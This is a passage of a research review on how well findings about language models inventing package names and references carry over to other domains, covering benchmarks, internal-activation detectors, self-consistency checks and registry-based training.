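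Haiku is the only model in both tests, so they don't show any two models ranking in a different order. The closest evidence of a reversal comes from neighbouring versions. Naser found much lower rates for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.1 than for Haiku, while Churilov found higher rates for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 than for Haiku. It is plausible that the order of the companies' models really changes between the tests, but the newer versions may simply differ from the older ones.

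Many of Naser's prompts also required at least eight papers, while Churilov's required working code, which a model could often write without naming any package. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort to save money, which may have raised its rate. His five models' rates per mention were within 1.4 percentage points of one another, while Naser's ten ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, so small differences in method could reorder Churilov's models much more easily.

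HalluHard avoids most of these problems, and its rankings are fairly stable across domains. Fan and colleagues tested 15 model configurations without search. Rank correlations calculated from their results are 0.88 to 0.96 among law, research and medicine, and 0.72 to 0.86 between those three and code (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship). The main exception is DeepSeek Reasoner, which had the highest rate for code but was in the middle for the other three domains.

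Haiku 4.5 had one of the four highest rates in each of HalluHard's four domains, including code, so its good result on packages didn't carry over to another programming test or to other kinds of reference. HalluHard's code questions may be harder. They cover Scala, R and Elixir as well as Python, some ask for lists of specialised libraries, and invented functions count as well as invented packages.

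These correlations probably overstate how well rankings carry over between domains for the models someone would seriously consider. The 15 configurations range from GPT-5-nano to flagship models, and a large gap in ability tends to show up in every domain. The order of the best systems is less stable. With search, Opus 4.5 had a much lower rate than GPT-5.2 for research (29.6% against 52.6%) but a higher one for code (29.0% against 15.8%). The same model also judged every domain, so any bias towards a particular writing style would make the rankings look more alike.

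We can reasonably expect a model that invents far fewer references than another to be more reliable in domains without a registry too. But a difference of a few points between two current flagship models is little evidence of which is more reliable there.

### Patterns beyond the registry

Fan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that included subjects without a registry. They wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Some were about obscure research papers or works by little-known artists in local galleries. Others used the same wording but named papers and artworks that don't exist. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and guess at the ones about obscure real items. The pattern was similar for papers, which registries list, and for artworks, which have no complete registry.

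The researchers suggest that models are more likely to guess about an obscure item than an invented one because the training text contains a few traces of the obscure item and none of the invented one. They found no clear effect of subject, though with 50 questions per group they could have missed a moderate one. The result fits the large difference between famous and obscure papers in registry tests. How widely people have written about something seems to matter more than whether it is a paper or a painting.

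A skew toward prominent scientists seems to extend from fabricated references to real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that real scientists named in invented references had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in papers that probably contained fabrications also favoured more prominent scientists than the references in similar papers did. These genuine references would pass a registry check, so fabrications may be a visible sign of a wider bias in what models recommend. But people who accept a model's references unchecked may also know the literature less well and cite famous names for that reason. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

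Not every pattern carries over from citations to code. In HalluHard's three citation domains, models hallucinated more as a conversation went on, partly because they repeated their own bad references. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. In code, the hallucination rate fell, apparently because follow-up questions dealt with narrower problems.

### Detectors trained on one kind of error

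Chen, Quan and colleagues trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, but the classifiers did not generalize even from one field of a reference to another. This is evidence that false output does not all come from one process inside a model. If it did, a detector trained on fabricated references could find false claims anywhere.

Gao and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, which transform the text one token at a time, predict whether its answer will be wrong. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the same neurons predict errors in different subjects. They ran five small open models on questions about general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and code. For each subject, they trained a classifier that picked out a small set of predictive neurons, then tested it on all six subjects.

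On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. The code classifiers were weak even on code, but the gap is similar without code, 0.82 against 0.59. Classifiers transferred best between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in both directions. Some did worse than chance on a new subject, because activity that predicted wrong answers in one subject predicted right answers in another.

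The detectors clearly failed, but their failure is weaker evidence about how models invent things, because the researchers labelled every wrong answer a hallucination. In their finance test, a model classifies the tone of a sentence, and in their code test, it judges whether some code has a security flaw. A model that gets these wrong has misjudged something without making anything up, and none of the tests requires it to give a reference.

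The neurons may not cause the errors either. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off, the share of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Retraining a classifier on the same subject with a different random seed also selected a set of neurons that shared less than half its members with the first. Different subjects would therefore yield somewhat different neurons even if the underlying process were the same. All five models have at most eight billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

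Other detectors have similar trouble outside the benchmark they were trained on. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) built classifiers that beat earlier methods on average across three benchmarks but didn't generalise from one benchmark to another. Training the classifiers on two benchmarks in turn reduced the drop in performance in some cases.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models to find errors they had planted in Chinese and English text and in records of AI agents at work. Both models improved on new examples from the same benchmark. On other benchmarks, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. The researchers suspect that their planted errors differ from the errors in those benchmarks.

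A detector trained on fabricated references will probably have the same problem. A registry can supply millions of labelled examples, but the detector may learn to recognize fake titles rather than signs that a model is making something up.

### Asking the model again

A person can ask the model about its own reference before looking anything up. Agrawal and colleagues call "Does this paper exist?" a direct question and "Who wrote this paper?" an indirect one. They asked each model the indirect question three times in separate sessions, then had the model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. The idea comes from detectives, who question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. If the model has learned about a paper, its answers should list the same authors each time. If the title is fabricated, the authors will probably differ between answers.

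The indirect question separated GPT-4's real titles from its invented ones with a score of 0.878, measured on the same scale as the neuron classifiers. The best direct question scored about the same, at 0.887. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining both kinds worked best for every model. Neither kind of question worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models or GPT-3.

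The method fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and each time attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject a genuine paper when the model can reproduce its title but not its authors.

This check needs no registry, although Agrawal and colleagues needed a search engine to measure how well it worked. They left other kinds of false output to future work, and suggested asking for "notable, distinguishing details" about the item in question. That would suit a painting or a company, but it is less clear what to ask about a claim that a drug reduces pain.

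A related check does work on ordinary facts. Kalai and colleagues (the 2026 paper) had four models answer every SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the researchers counted the response as "I don't know" if they didn't. The published scores imply these shares of right and wrong answers:

| Model | Right, one answer, % | Right, with check, % | Wrong, one answer, % | Wrong, with check, % |
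|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Opus, but it also removed some right ones. This is the best evidence that a method for catching invented references can work elsewhere. The method probably carries over because there are many ways to be wrong in any domain, so two guesses seldom agree.

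By the same reasoning, the check will fail on yes-or-no questions, where two guesses agree at least half the time, and on falsehoods the model learned from its training text, which it will repeat consistently. The check should therefore work best on claims that most resemble identifiers, such as names, dates and exact figures.

Because the check lowers accuracy, a developer who cares about accuracy scores has a reason not to use it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, for example that "I don't know" earns half a point. With the rule stated, the models that used the check scored higher at every penalty tested, including zero, where they used it to choose the better of the two answers instead of to abstain. Without the check, all four models were overconfident. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, they scored below zero and would have done better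 to decline every question.

### Training against a registry

Researchers can also use registries to train models. In *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), Spracklen and three colleagues use package registries to label the names a model produces as valid or invented, then train the model to stop producing the invented ones. Churilov calls the method "adaptive unlearning".

It is unclear whether such training changes how a model handles papers, court cases or ordinary claims. If it mainly makes particular package names less likely, it should have little effect elsewhere. If the model learns to decline whenever it is unsure, its other answers could improve too. The training could also do harm, since a model that learns to replace an unknown package with a familiar one might do the same with sources.

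What detectors learn from one kind of error seldom helps them with another, which suggests a narrow effect. But the comparison is loose, because a detector classifies other people's text, while here a model changes its own answers. Fan and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement fine-tuning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, so training for one purpose can at least change how readily a model declines to answer.

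The experiment would need fairly few resources. Researchers could take one open model before and after training on package names, and test both versions on the same SimpleQA questions, questions about obscure artworks, and requests for papers and court cases. They would need to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. If wrong answers fell in every domain while right answers held steady, training against a registry would have taught the model something general about its own uncertainty. If refusals rose just as much on questions it used to get right as on questions it used to get wrong, the training would only have made it more cautious.
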